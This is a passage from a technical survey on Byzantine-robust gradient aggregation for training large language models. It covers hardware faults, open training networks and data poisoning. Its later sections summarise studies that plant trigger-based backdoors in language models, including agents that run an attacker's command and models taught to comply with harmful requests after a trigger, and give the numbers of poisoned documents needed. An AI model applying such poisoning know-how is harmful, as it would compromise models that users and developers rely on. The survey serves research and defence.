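The protocol cannot protect federated learning, because validators need the data behind a gradient to recompute it. Comparing hashes also requires the recomputed gradient to match bit for bit, which is difficult when peers use different hardware.

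An open project also has to stop banned attackers from returning under new names. Gorbunov and colleagues propose not using a newcomer's gradients until T of them have passed random checks. An attacker with one GPU gains little by dividing its time between two identities. If T is 10 and each identity computes half of its gradients honestly, the expected number of identities that pass is only 0.002. This part of the design is a heuristic without a convergence proof.

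### Sending a few numbers instead of a gradient

Zero-order optimization estimates how steeply the loss rises in a random direction by evaluating the model at two nearby points, instead of computing the gradient. Egger, Bakshi and Bitar (2025) combine it with robust aggregation in *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*. They call such a method FedByZO in *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Scalable Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*.

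The server and clients generate the same random direction from a shared seed. Each client moves its parameters slightly forwards and backwards along this direction, measures the loss at both points and sends the server the slope, which is a single number. The server applies a robust rule such as the trimmed mean to these slopes and sends back the result, and they all take the same step along the direction. The server can also use several directions at once.

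A client that sends 20,000 slopes transmits about 80 KB in total, while a single gradient of RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, takes 1.4 GB in 4-byte numbers. Clients also need less memory because they skip the backward pass that computes gradients. Egger and colleagues cite earlier work in which this reduced memory use by up to a factor of 12.

Twelve clients, three of them Byzantine, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large using one direction per step. Their data differed moderately from client to client. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

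| Task | No attack | Worst of four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 92.9% | 91.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 84.3% | 76.1% |
| Type of question | 94.7% | 87.7% |

Sending only one slope still leaves the √d factor. If the true gradient has length ‖g‖, the slope in a random direction is typically about ‖g‖/√d, while honest workers' slopes still vary by σ. In the Gaussian example with ten Byzantine workers among 100, the attacker can shift the median slope by 0.14σ. Relative to the true slope, this shift is 0.14σ√d/‖g‖, the same as the relative bias of the coordinate-wise median on full gradients.

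The drawback of small messages is that each step uses very little of the gradient. In a test with a fixed total of 20,000 slopes, accuracy was about the same with one, two, four or eight directions per step, so using fewer directions took proportionally more steps to reach about the same accuracy. Zero-order methods are therefore mainly useful for fine-tuning, where a few effective directions often account for most of the improvement.

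The theory does not yet explain why training succeeds with one direction. One theorem requires the number of directions to grow in proportion to d, which would cancel the savings. The other adds an assumption about the loss, but has error terms proportional to d divided by the number of directions. It also requires about 1,100 directions for a run of 20,000 steps with six honest clients and a 1% chance of failure.

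*FeedSign* (2025) reduces the message to one bit, the sign of the slope. A Byzantine client then has only one vote and can't gain influence by sending a large number. With one Byzantine client among five, FeedSign kept its accuracy when fine-tuning an image model, whereas averaging the slopes failed completely.

### Low-rank adapters and compressed updates

Low-rank adapters keep the original weights fixed and train a small correction to each weight matrix, written as the product of two thin matrices. A matrix with 8,192 rows and columns has 67 million entries, while a rank-16 correction to it has about 262,000 trainable parameters, 256 times fewer. If the same ratio held for the whole 70-billion-parameter model, 100 gradients would take 55 GB and fit on a single 80 GB GPU.

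In return, the model can change only in ways the adapter's thin matrices allow, which is often enough for fine-tuning but restrictive when training from scratch. A gradient with fewer entries does not guarantee a smaller relative bias, because that bias depends on the noise scale of the adapter's gradients.

Aggregation is also more complicated if clients train their adapters for several steps before sending them. Suppose an adapter's two factors are single numbers, and one client has 1 and 1 while another has 3 and 3. Their corrections are the products, 1 and 9, which average 5, but averaging each factor separately gives 2 × 2 = 4. Robust rules applied separately to the factors have the same problem, so their output can be close to the honest mean of each factor without being close to the mean correction.

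Another way to shorten messages is to train one block of the model at a time, as in *ParaBlock* (2025). In its fine-tuning tests, this used less GPU memory than low-rank adapters. All clients send updates for the same block, so a robust rule can compare them directly.

Top-k compression, in which each worker sends only the k largest entries of its gradient, works less well with robust rules. If fewer than half of the workers send an entry for a given parameter, the coordinate-wise median for that parameter is zero, and the parameter does not change. Rare words cause the same problem in uncompressed gradients. Workers can avoid choosing different entries by using a shared seed to select the same ones at random, but each message then omits most of the gradient, including many of its large entries.

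### The cost of hiding individual gradients

A gradient can reveal private training data, so participants may want to hide theirs from everyone else, including the machines that aggregate them. Cryptography allows this, but sorting and comparing encrypted numbers takes a lot of computation. *PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by dividing the encrypted parameters among several servers. The servers compute the statistics that the robust rule needs and multiply them by a secret random number, which preserves their order, before decrypting and sorting them. The system ran up to 100 times faster than one earlier system and up to ten times faster than another.

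*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) avoids sorting by computing the median from a series of counts. For each parameter, the participants count how many of their values lie below a test value. If more than half do, the median is lower than the test value, and otherwise it is higher. Each count halves the remaining range, so 15 rounds narrow a range of length 2 to less than 0.0001. Counts are sums, so an ordinary all-reduce could compute this median if no worker tampered with the sums.

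In Giskard, each participant splits its answer, 0 or 1, into secret shares that reveal nothing on their own, and sends them to a small committee. The committee checks that the hidden answer is 0 or 1, so a Byzantine participant can change a count by at most one. Committees pass the sums up a tree, and the committee at the top adds random noise for differential privacy before revealing the total. The protocol tolerates Byzantine participants as long as they make up less than a quarter of all participants.

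Each participant's traffic is of order d × (number of rounds) × log³ n, for d parameters and n participants. In tests with up to a million participants, the traffic was nearly a thousand times less than the closest competitor's. But with 10,000 participants and 15 rounds, the formula gives more than 10,000 numbers per parameter, ignoring constants, while an ordinary all-reduce needs about two.

The privacy noise also makes robustness depend on the dimension. Every count for every parameter uses up part of the privacy budget, so more parameters require more noise in each count. In the guarantee of Touat and colleagues, this noise lowers the number of Byzantine participants that the median can tolerate by about

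√(K ln(2K/β)/ρ),

where K is the total number of counts, β is the allowed chance of failure and ρ is the privacy budget. With 15 rounds, ρ = 1 and β = 0.01, a single aggregation of a million parameters reduces the tolerated number by about 18,000. For a billion parameters, the reduction is about 660,000, so even a network of a million participants would be too small for the guarantee to apply.

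## What large-model training does about faulty workers

Google and ByteDance have published accounts of how they train large language models, and neither describes using robust aggregation. They combine gradients in the ordinary way and rely on other systems to find a faulty machine, remove it and repeat the affected steps. Open projects cannot trust their participants, and at least one checks random samples of the work and pays only for work that passes. Researchers have tested robust aggregation rules only on much smaller models.

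### Averaging in company data centres

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes synchronous data-parallel training across several groups of 8,960 chips, spread over more than one data centre. The two main improvements in fault handling were a way to continue with fewer chips after a local failure and a faster way to find chips that compute wrong results, neither of which changes how the gradients are combined.

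ByteDance manages its training clusters with a system called ByteRobust. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that one corrupted gradient can contaminate the update on every worker, and that it is then hard to tell from the combined gradient where the error came from. ByteRobust therefore searches for the machine responsible.

In the sense used for robust rules, these clusters have far fewer workers than chips. In one ByteDance test, a model with 256 billion parameters ran on 16,384 GPUs, but each copy took up 128 of them, so there were only 128 copies. Each copy computed gradients on different data and would count as one worker, so n would be 128, close to the 100 workers in the examples above.

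Most interruptions do not involve wrong gradients. In three months, ByteDance's platform recorded about 55,000 incidents. Errors reported by the GPU software made up 36% of them, deliberate restarts to change code or data 17%, and jobs that hung 10%. Invalid numbers in the computation accounted for only 0.3%, and bad data or faulty code can also cause those. A machine that stops or reports an error does not corrupt the average gradient, because the others can wait for a replacement. Robust aggregation would help only with machines that keep running and return wrong numbers.

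### How often chips return wrong numbers

Three companies' estimates of how often silent data corruption occurs are similar. *Gemini* (2023), Google's first report on its Gemini models, gives a figure of one event every week or two. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to such corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, or one every nine days. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, which would be one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs.

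These rates count incidents, but a defective chip may corrupt many steps before anyone notices. During the Gemini 2.5 run, the system repeated suspicious steps, about 0.25% of the total, and 6% of the repeats confirmed a hardware error, which works out to about one corrupted step in 6,700.

Faulty workers' errors are usually small. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they computed wrong results. They paired each with a healthy machine, trained the same language model on both, and reset the faulty machine's parameters to the correct values after every step. The largest error on any machine was 5.1% of the length of the correct gradient, and the median machine's largest error was 0.8%. If one of 128 model copies had an error of 5.1%, the average gradient would move by 0.04% of the length of that copy's gradient.

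Small errors still added up when Ma and colleagues stopped resetting the parameters. The models on the faulty machines drifted away from the correct ones, although their training losses were almost identical. In fine-tuning on question-answering tasks, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's, and their answers differed no more than if the training examples had come in a different order. But on one machine the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the resulting model answered no test question correctly. Each faulty machine trained its model alone, so the test was harsher than a large run in which most machines are healthy.

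Some errors are enormous. Lei and colleagues repeated one matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a defective GPU. The correct value of one entry was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. A single infinite entry makes the average infinite. Training software can easily check for infinite values, but such checks did not catch most of the 18 incidents.

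Training programs also commonly clip the averaged gradient, which limits the damage from a single huge number. If one coordinate of the average is 10²⁰ and the rest are ordinary, the clipped gradient points almost entirely along that coordinate, so training loses roughly one step and one parameter moves too far. Clipping does not help if the wrong number is infinite or if the error is of ordinary size.

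### Finding the faulty machine

ByteRobust monitors the loss and the length of the gradient, and treats a fivefold increase in either as a sign of a fault. If training produces invalid numbers and the cause is not clear from the logs, the system pauses the job and tries increasingly resource-intensive remedies. It first runs hardware tests, one of which checks the result of a short calculation bit for bit against the correct answer. If every machine passes, it restarts training in case the fault was temporary. If training fails again, it goes back to an older version of the code, and if that also fails, it replays the job on groups of machines.

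Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is faulty. ByteRobust first divides them into six groups of four consecutive machines, and each group replays a smaller version of the job. It then regroups the machines by the remainder when their number is divided by six, and the new groups repeat the test. If the group with machines 12 to 15 goes wrong in the first test and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 goes wrong in the second, machine 13 is the faulty one, because it is the only machine in both groups. Wan and colleagues report that only 1.23% of failures in 19 very large jobs required this procedure. A three-month run on 9,600 GPUs, using all of ByteRobust's measures, spent up to 97% of its time on productive training.

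The method works best when only one machine is at fault, which Wan and colleagues say is the usual case, and when the fault reappears during the replay. The fault may often not reappear. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one defective GPU, and only one run went wrong. Standard diagnostic software has a similar weakness, and finds only about 70% of faulty GPUs in ByteDance's production clusters.

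Lei and colleagues therefore built Aegis, which checks calculations while training runs. One of its checks uses a simple property of matrix multiplication. Suppose a GPU has to multiply

A = (1 2; 3 4) and B = (5 6; 7 8),

where semicolons separate the rows. The product is (19 22; 43 50), and its rows add up to 41 and 93. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these two numbers also gives 41 and 93. If the GPU had returned 23 instead of 22, the first row would add up to 42, and the mismatch would reveal the error. For matrices with thousands of rows, the check takes far less arithmetic than the multiplication itself.

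Language models train with numbers that have only two or three significant digits, so rounding can make the two sums differ even on a healthy GPU. Aegis reduces these differences by using the more precise running totals that modern GPUs keep internally. When a difference still looks suspicious, Aegis saves the inputs and repeats the calculation later, when the GPU would otherwise be idle. It reports a fault only if the repeated result differs from the original. It also compares results that training computes twice anyway, for example when a program discards intermediate values to save memory and later recalculates them.

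Aegis, ByteDance's check for silent corruption, slowed training on about 10,000 GPUs by 0.86%. After ByteDance introduced it, the company's other checks found only one more case. This suggests that Aegis catches most cases, although nobody knows how many escaped every check.

*TrainSDC* adds more to running time, between 1.65% and 6.76% in tests on two models with about a billion parameters or fewer. It recalculates only the part of each layer where errors had the most lasting effects, and monitors or rescales other values. Altenbernd and colleagues look for harmful parameter updates and repeat the latest training step when they find one. They tested this on models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

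Ma and colleagues suggest adding a spare copy of the model that repeats the work of a different copy at each step. With 128 copies, this would require 0.8% more hardware and check each copy about once every 128 steps. Healthy machines must produce identical results, so the comparison needs no statistical threshold. But if a defective copy makes an error in only one step in 1,000, the spare copy would take 128,000 steps on average to catch it.

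### What robust averaging would cost instead

When every worker is healthy, robust rules also use the gradients less efficiently than an average does. With normally distributed noise, the coordinate-wise median of 100 gradients is about as noisy as the average of 64. A trimmed mean that drops ten values at each end is about as noisy as an average of 94. The table compares these losses in efficiency with the overhead of detecting faults.

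| Method | Cost when nothing is wrong |
|---|---|
| Spare copy of the model, 128 copies | 0.8% more hardware |
| Aegis | 0.86% of training speed |
| TrainSDC | 1.65–6.76% of training time |
| Trimmed mean, ten of 100 values dropped at each end | Equivalent to losing 6% of the batch |
| Coordinate-wise median, 100 workers | Equivalent to losing 36% of the batch |

The last two figures don't include the computation needed to apply the rule. They matter less when the batch size is well above the noise scale. None of the losses in the table grows simply because a model has more parameters.

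Detection also lets a data-centre operator recover the correct gradient exactly, by repeating the calculation on a healthy machine. The operator can do this because it owns the data and can make the computation reproducible. A robust rule leaves some error and may keep including a defective machine's gradients in the average for months.

Detection would be much less reliable against an attacker inside the cluster. An alarm for sudden changes in the length of the averaged gradient would miss a worker that reversed the gradient's direction without changing its length. The loss would eventually rise, but a patient attacker could make smaller changes that are harder to notice. Companies therefore rely on keeping attackers out of their clusters and on broken chips not coordinating or adapting.

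### Open training runs

Some projects train language models on computers that belong to many different people. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) mention two such models in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*: Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, and Templar's TEMPLAR-I, with 1 billion. Both used data parallelism, so every participant needed enough memory for the whole model.

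An earlier project, Subnet 9 of the Bittensor network, did not combine gradients. Bittensor pays participants in its own cryptocurrency. Each participant trained a complete model, with between 700 million and 14 billion parameters, and the best model won the reward. Because the models were trained separately, a malicious participant could not damage anyone else's. However, participants duplicated one another's work, and the reward gave them a reason to keep good models to themselves.

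IOTA, the successor to this competition, splits one model among the participants, who are called miners. Anyone may register. A central computer, the orchestrator, coordinates the training, and validators check the miners' work:

1. The orchestrator assigns each new miner some of the model's layers. At the next full synchronization, the miner copies the current weights of those layers from other miners.
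2. The miner receives intermediate results from miners with earlier layers, processes them and passes them on. It later does the same in reverse to compute gradients.
3. A validator picks a miner at random without telling it, starts from the same weights and repeats its calculations.
4. The validator compares its own results with the miner's by cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point in the same direction.
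5. If they agree closely enough, the miner receives a score equal to the number of backward passes it completed. The score counts for a fixed period and then drops to zero.
6. The network pays each miner according to its current scores.

The orchestrator merges weights only from miners that have completed a minimum number of batches. Miners with the same layers then take an ordinary average of their weights in separate slices, with some redundancy to reveal false results.

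How quickly the scheme catches a cheat depends on how many miners it can check. If validators check 5% of the miners in each period, a miner that cheats once has a 95% chance of escaping. A miner that cheats in every period has a 36% chance of escaping for 20 periods and a 1% chance of escaping for 90. The reward makes steady cheating unattractive to people who take part for money, but someone who wants to ruin the model may not care about losing a payment, and the scheme doesn't limit how much damage an unchecked miner can do.

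The comparison in step 4 can also miss errors. Honest results can differ slightly, for example if a miner or validator skipped some data, so the validator has to accept less than perfect agreement. If it accepted any cosine similarity above 0.99, a miner could add a perpendicular error of 14% of the correct vector's length. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so a vector multiplied by 1,000 would pass unless the validator checked its length separately.

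Quinque and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. They also propose estimating how much each miner contributes to the loss by comparing different routes through the network, but the first release did not include this method. Their primer therefore explains how IOTA should discourage cheating but does not establish how well a billion-parameter run would survive a determined attack.

### Splitting the model weakens the honest majority

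IOTA uses pipeline parallelism, in which each participant holds only some of the layers. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2023) explains why this makes robust aggregation harder. A participant receives intermediate results only from the one before it, so it has nothing to compare them with, and if they are wrong, its own output will be wrong too. Intermediate results also vary more from one example to another than gradients do, so taking a median of several would be less accurate.

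If the model has several copies, a robust rule can still compare the gradients of participants who hold the same layers. But one malicious participant can spoil all the gradients in its copy, since every result passes through the whole chain. The table shows what share of copies would have no malicious participants if they were spread at random.

| Participants per copy | 1% malicious | 10% malicious |
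|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 8 | 92% | 43% |
| 16 | 85% | 19% |
| 64 | 53% | 0.1% |

When each copy of the model is split across eight participants, an attacker who controls a tenth of all participants can spoil more than half of the copies, and no robust rule can then guarantee a bounded error. Larger models need more participants per copy if each participant has the same amount of memory. Model size therefore does create a problem for robust aggregation here, but the cause is splitting the model, not √d.

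Lu and colleagues propose checking each part of the pipeline by repeating some of its calculations, which uses more memory and slows training. These checks work without a majority of clean copies, but they must be run by trustworthy machines, or by enough independent ones that an attacker is unlikely to control them all.

### Checking samples in reinforcement learning

After learning from text, language models often go through reinforcement learning, in which they generate answers to questions and learn from those that receive a high reward. Participants can share this work by exchanging only the answers. Each participant then calculates its own update, so there are no gradients to aggregate, and message size does not grow with the model.

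A participant can still send a harmful answer. The reward may depend only on whether the final result is correct and in the right format, so an answer can earn full marks even if its explanation contains something the model should not learn. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested two ways of checking for this:

- If all participants use the same model, the recipient can calculate how likely that model was to produce each word. An answer that contains very unlikely words probably came from somewhere else.
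- A separate language model can read the answer and reject it if the content looks wrong or out of place. This also works when participants use different models.

The checks stopped up to 100% of attempts to insert unwanted content, but they let through correct answers that were unnecessarily long, which can teach a model to waste computing time. A length limit helps, but it also rejects honest answers to questions that need a long explanation.

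### The largest tests of robust rules

Tests of robust aggregation have used much smaller models than the data-centre and open runs. The table lists several of these tests, including some of the largest.

| Work | Model | Parameters | Workers | Byzantine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guerraoui and colleagues | Image classifier | 80,000 | 15 | 20% or 40% |
| Bolatov and colleagues | Image classifier | 109,000 | 20 | 15% |
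| Bolatov and colleagues | Small GPT, predicts characters | 400,000 | 20 | 15% |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Image classifier | 1.7 million | 100 | 20% |
| Gorbunov and colleagues | ALBERT-large, a language model | 18 million | 16 or 64 | 44% or 48% |
| Lee and colleagues | BERT, fine-tuned | 134 million | 20 | 20% |
| Zuo and colleagues | VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 50 | 30% in some tests |
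| Egger and colleagues | RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 355 million | 12 | 25% |

Malinovsky and colleagues also trained a language model with 38 million parameters under attack. The model in ByteDance's three-month run had more than 70 billion, about 1,800 times as many. The largest model in the table, RoBERTa-large, was already pretrained, and its workers sent single numbers instead of gradients.

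Blagoev, Cox and colleagues wrote in *Go With The Flow* (September 2025) that work on training large language models with Byzantine participants "is non-existent". Their system spreads a model over volunteers' computers and tolerates participants who crash or leave, but not malicious ones. They tested it on models with 300 million and 7 billion parameters.

The remark was already too strong, because Gorbunov and colleagues had trained ALBERT-large under attack, and Lu and colleagues had tested an attack and a defence for pipelines. The remark was closer to the truth for models with billions of parameters. The 2026 experiments by Bolatov and colleagues and by Malinovsky and colleagues added more language models, but both were small. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar still rated research on Byzantine robustness in distributed fine-tuning as "Early" in *Vision Paper* (November 2026).

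### Why nobody has tested larger models

As described above, a trimmed mean needs no more traffic than a ring all-reduce, and filtering with 100 workers adds well under 1% to the arithmetic. Overhead is therefore a possible reason for large-model training not to use some robust rules, but not all of them.

An experiment with a billion parameters would also take little compute. Training such a model on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 80 hours on a GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Aach and colleagues trained 178 language models on that amount of text just to measure gradient noise. The lack of similar experiments with robust rules probably has more to do with researchers' habit of reusing the same small image datasets so that they can compare results, so it is weak evidence that the rules would fail.

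Some methods could still be too inefficient at the scale of a full training run. A company would not accept the median's loss of efficiency to deal with a fault that occurs once a week and that Aegis can usually find with less than 1% overhead. But the main reason a company would not use a robust rule is that it doesn't need one, since it controls the machines and can repeat any calculation it doubts.

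Open projects need more protection, and IOTA also repeats calculations to catch cheating. Its validators can do this because they have access to the training data. They catch more cheating when they repeat a larger share of the work, but the share they need does not depend on the number of parameters. A robust rule could serve as a second defence by limiting the damage from a miner that nobody has checked yet. No published test shows how well this combination would work with billions of parameters.

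Repeating calculations is impossible when participants keep their data private. Jiang and colleagues discuss hospitals, law firms and communities that might jointly fine-tune a language model on their own preferences without sharing the underlying judgments. They would exchange small adapters instead of whole models, but it would still be hard to tell an attacker from an honest participant with unusual views. For example, updates from a community that distrusts medical institutions may look just like those from someone spreading false medical information. Jiang and colleagues suggest using a few trusted participants as a reference, but acknowledge that this would not fully solve the problem. Their experiments used five participants and a model of about 16 million parameters, and did not include an attack.

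## Data poisoning and model size

A company that controls its machines still trains on text written by strangers. Repeating a calculation on a healthy chip does not protect against poisoned text, because a poisoned document gives the same gradient every time. If poisoned text did harm mainly by shifting the average gradient, the √d argument would apply, and larger models would be harder to protect. Experiments do find that larger models are easier to poison relative to the amount of data they train on, but a shift in the average gradient explains this poorly.

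### How poisoned data acts through gradients

A poisoned document affects training only through its gradient. The attacker chooses the document's words, but the model's current parameters then determine the gradient, so the attacker has less freedom than a Byzantine worker.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that in one setting this restriction makes no difference. In personalised federated learning, each user i has a local model θᵢ, and a global model ρ ties the local models together. Training minimizes

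Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ) + λ Σ ‖ρ − θᵢ‖²,

where Lᵢ is the loss on user i's data and λ sets the strength of the tie. The theorem assumes that the losses are convex, that the learning rate is constant, and that any user who supplies enough honest data ends up with the local model they prefer. Suppose an attacker can steer the global model to some target by sending gradients that settle down to a fixed value. Then there is also a dataset that brings the global model as close to that target as the attacker likes. The converse holds too.

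The proof first replaces the attacker's gradients with a fixed local model that has the same effect on the global model, and then replaces that local model with data that produce it in training. For example, suppose each model is a single number and ten honest users have enough data to keep their local models at 0. With a squared penalty on the distance between each local model and the global one, the global model is the average of the local ones, so an attacker who wants it to equal 1 needs a local model of 11. In linear regression, where a model θ predicts θx for an input x, the attacker can get this local model by submitting many examples that label x with 11x. On handwritten digits, 2,000 crafted examples were enough for an effective attack on a linear classifier that also had 60,000 honest examples.

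The equivalence also implies a lower bound on the error caused by poisoned data, like the one from the two-cluster proof. If f of n users are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee an error below f/(n − f) times the largest distance between two honest users' preferred models.

The theorem does not cover deep networks because their data do not determine a single preferred set of parameters. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function. The theory still essentially applies when only the last layer is fine-tuned, provided the attacker can produce inputs with any internal representation the attack needs.

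In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) tested deep networks directly, searching for CIFAR-10 images that would produce gradients similar to malicious ones. An image has only 3,072 adjustable numbers, far fewer than most networks have parameters, so an exact match may not exist. With stochastic gradient descent and plain averaging, poisoning 1% of the data still made three of four runs diverge. With the Adam optimizer, poisoning 20% of the data lowered the best accuracy only from 67% to about 62%, although a 1% share of malicious gradients sent directly reduced it to random guessing. The attacker in these tests also saw the current parameters and made new images at every step, which someone publishing a web page cannot do.

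Robust rules designed for Byzantine workers can also be appropriate against poisoned data. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, studied losses whose gradient is large wherever the loss is well above its minimum. They proved that a trimmed mean with worker momentum reaches an error of order fG²/(nμ), where G² measures heterogeneity and μ is a constant of the loss. No comparable method can do better, even if the only fault of the f bad workers is poisoned data. If b of the m examples on every worker are poisoned as well, the error grows by about bσ²/(mμ), where σ² is the total variance of a single example's gradient. Shuffled web text resembles this case because a few bad documents are spread over all the workers.

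Data poisoning and Byzantine workers differ more in how they affect the model's performance on new data. For convex losses, *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) bounds how much the result can change when one honest example changes. Poisoning adds a term of order f/(n − f), whereas Byzantine workers can add one of order √(f/(n − 2f)) when they make up at least a third of the workers. A Byzantine worker can detect the changed example and alter its messages in response, while a poisoned dataset is fixed in advance.

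### The same 250 documents at every size

The largest test of how model size affects poisoning used a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch to produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

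They trained four model sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, the usual estimate of the most efficient amount, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. With three random seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models in total, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens each. The table shows the small share of the training data that 250 documents, or about 420,000 tokens, make up.

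| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. Souly and colleagues counted it as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. By the end of training, the increase exceeded 200. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models.

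In a second experiment, researchers resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. As the poisoned share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them fell into the same batch, perhaps because the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data.

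Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but included some poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface gave similar results.

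These backdoors were simple, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters. The pretraining experiments stopped before the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been distributed.

### Separating model size from the amount of data

In the main experiment, the larger models were also trained on more data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, varied only size by training three models on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data to work as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the agent ran that command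 at least once in 32 attempts.

| Parameters | Trigger already in the user's request | Trigger planted in other text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Larger models were therefore more vulnerable to the same poison in the same data. But this backdoor needed far more than 250 documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model executed the command on only 1.4% of prompts with a planted trigger. An attacker may need a nearly constant number of documents across model sizes for one simple behaviour, but many more for a complicated one that has to survive later training.

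Fine-tuning studies from 2026 had similar results. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that 15 poisoned examples reliably installed a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 23 in a 1.5-billion-parameter one. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 161 runs at a single model size, the number of poisoned examples determined whether a backdoor took hold, and no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750.

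Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

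They explain this with a regression model. In a simplified version, a is how strongly the model links German to the task of listing numbers, and t is how strongly it links German to the name. The poisoned examples always contain both the task and the name, so any values with a + t = 1 fit them, and training may put nearly all the weight on the task. Clean examples contain the task without the name, so fitting them requires a = 0, and t must then be 1. The name then triggers German in any conversation. A minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary, however much clean data the researchers added.

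General damage to a model follows a different pattern. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poisoning raises a language model's perplexity on clean text. The relative increase was roughly Cεᵃ, where ε here is the poisoned share of the data and C and a are fitted constants. Both grew with model size. A larger C means more damage, but a larger exponent a makes the damage fall faster as ε shrinks, so larger models need not be more sensitive when ε is very small. If an attacker can add only a fixed number of documents, both ε and this kind of damage fall as the dataset grows.

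### Whether these results support the √d argument

From Souly and colleagues' smallest model to their largest, the number of parameters d rose by a factor of about 22 and the poisoned share ε fell by the same factor. Under Gaussian noise, the worst-case bias of the simple robust rules is of order ε√d, so it would have fallen by a factor of 4.7. Under heavier-tailed noise, it is of order √(εd), so it would have stayed constant, as the attack's success did.

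This match is probably a coincidence. The formulas describe robust rules under a coordinated attack at every step, whereas poisoned documents appeared only occasionally in these models' training. Under the second formula, four times as much clean data would halve the effect on a model of fixed size. In the two smaller models, the effect stayed similar over that range, although the measurements may be too coarse to rule out a factor of two.

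A simpler explanation is that clean documents do not contain the trigger, so their gradients do little to undo what the model learns from the poisoned ones. Adding clean text then lowers the poisoned share of the data without cancelling the poison's effect. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which would explain why Hu and colleagues found them more vulnerable. Neither effect requires the attacker to move the average gradient far. The harm also differs from that in the √d argument, where an attacker introduces errors across all the parameters and makes the model worse for everyone.

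### Why a bound on bias can miss a backdoor

By a rough estimate, a backdoor may disturb the average gradient very little. Suppose the 13-billion-parameter model trains on a million tokens per step. About one in a thousand of its 260,000 steps then includes one of the 250 poisoned documents, alongside about 600 others of similar length. If the poisoned document's gradient is as far from the mean as an ordinary document's, it moves the average by 1/√600, or 4%, of the batch's usual random noise. With a noise scale of a million tokens, that noise is about as large as the true gradient, so the shift is also 4% of the gradient's length. By the earlier estimate, filtering that tolerates one bad worker in 100 allows a bias of about 10% at this batch size. The poison could therefore stay within the limits of even a strong rule.

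*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, which introduced RandEigen, acknowledges this gap. RandEigen works because many known attacks produce unusually large gradients, and removing outliers stopped the ten attacks tested. The paper says an attack might still succeed over the whole run by biasing each step only slightly, but it treats such attacks as out of scope.

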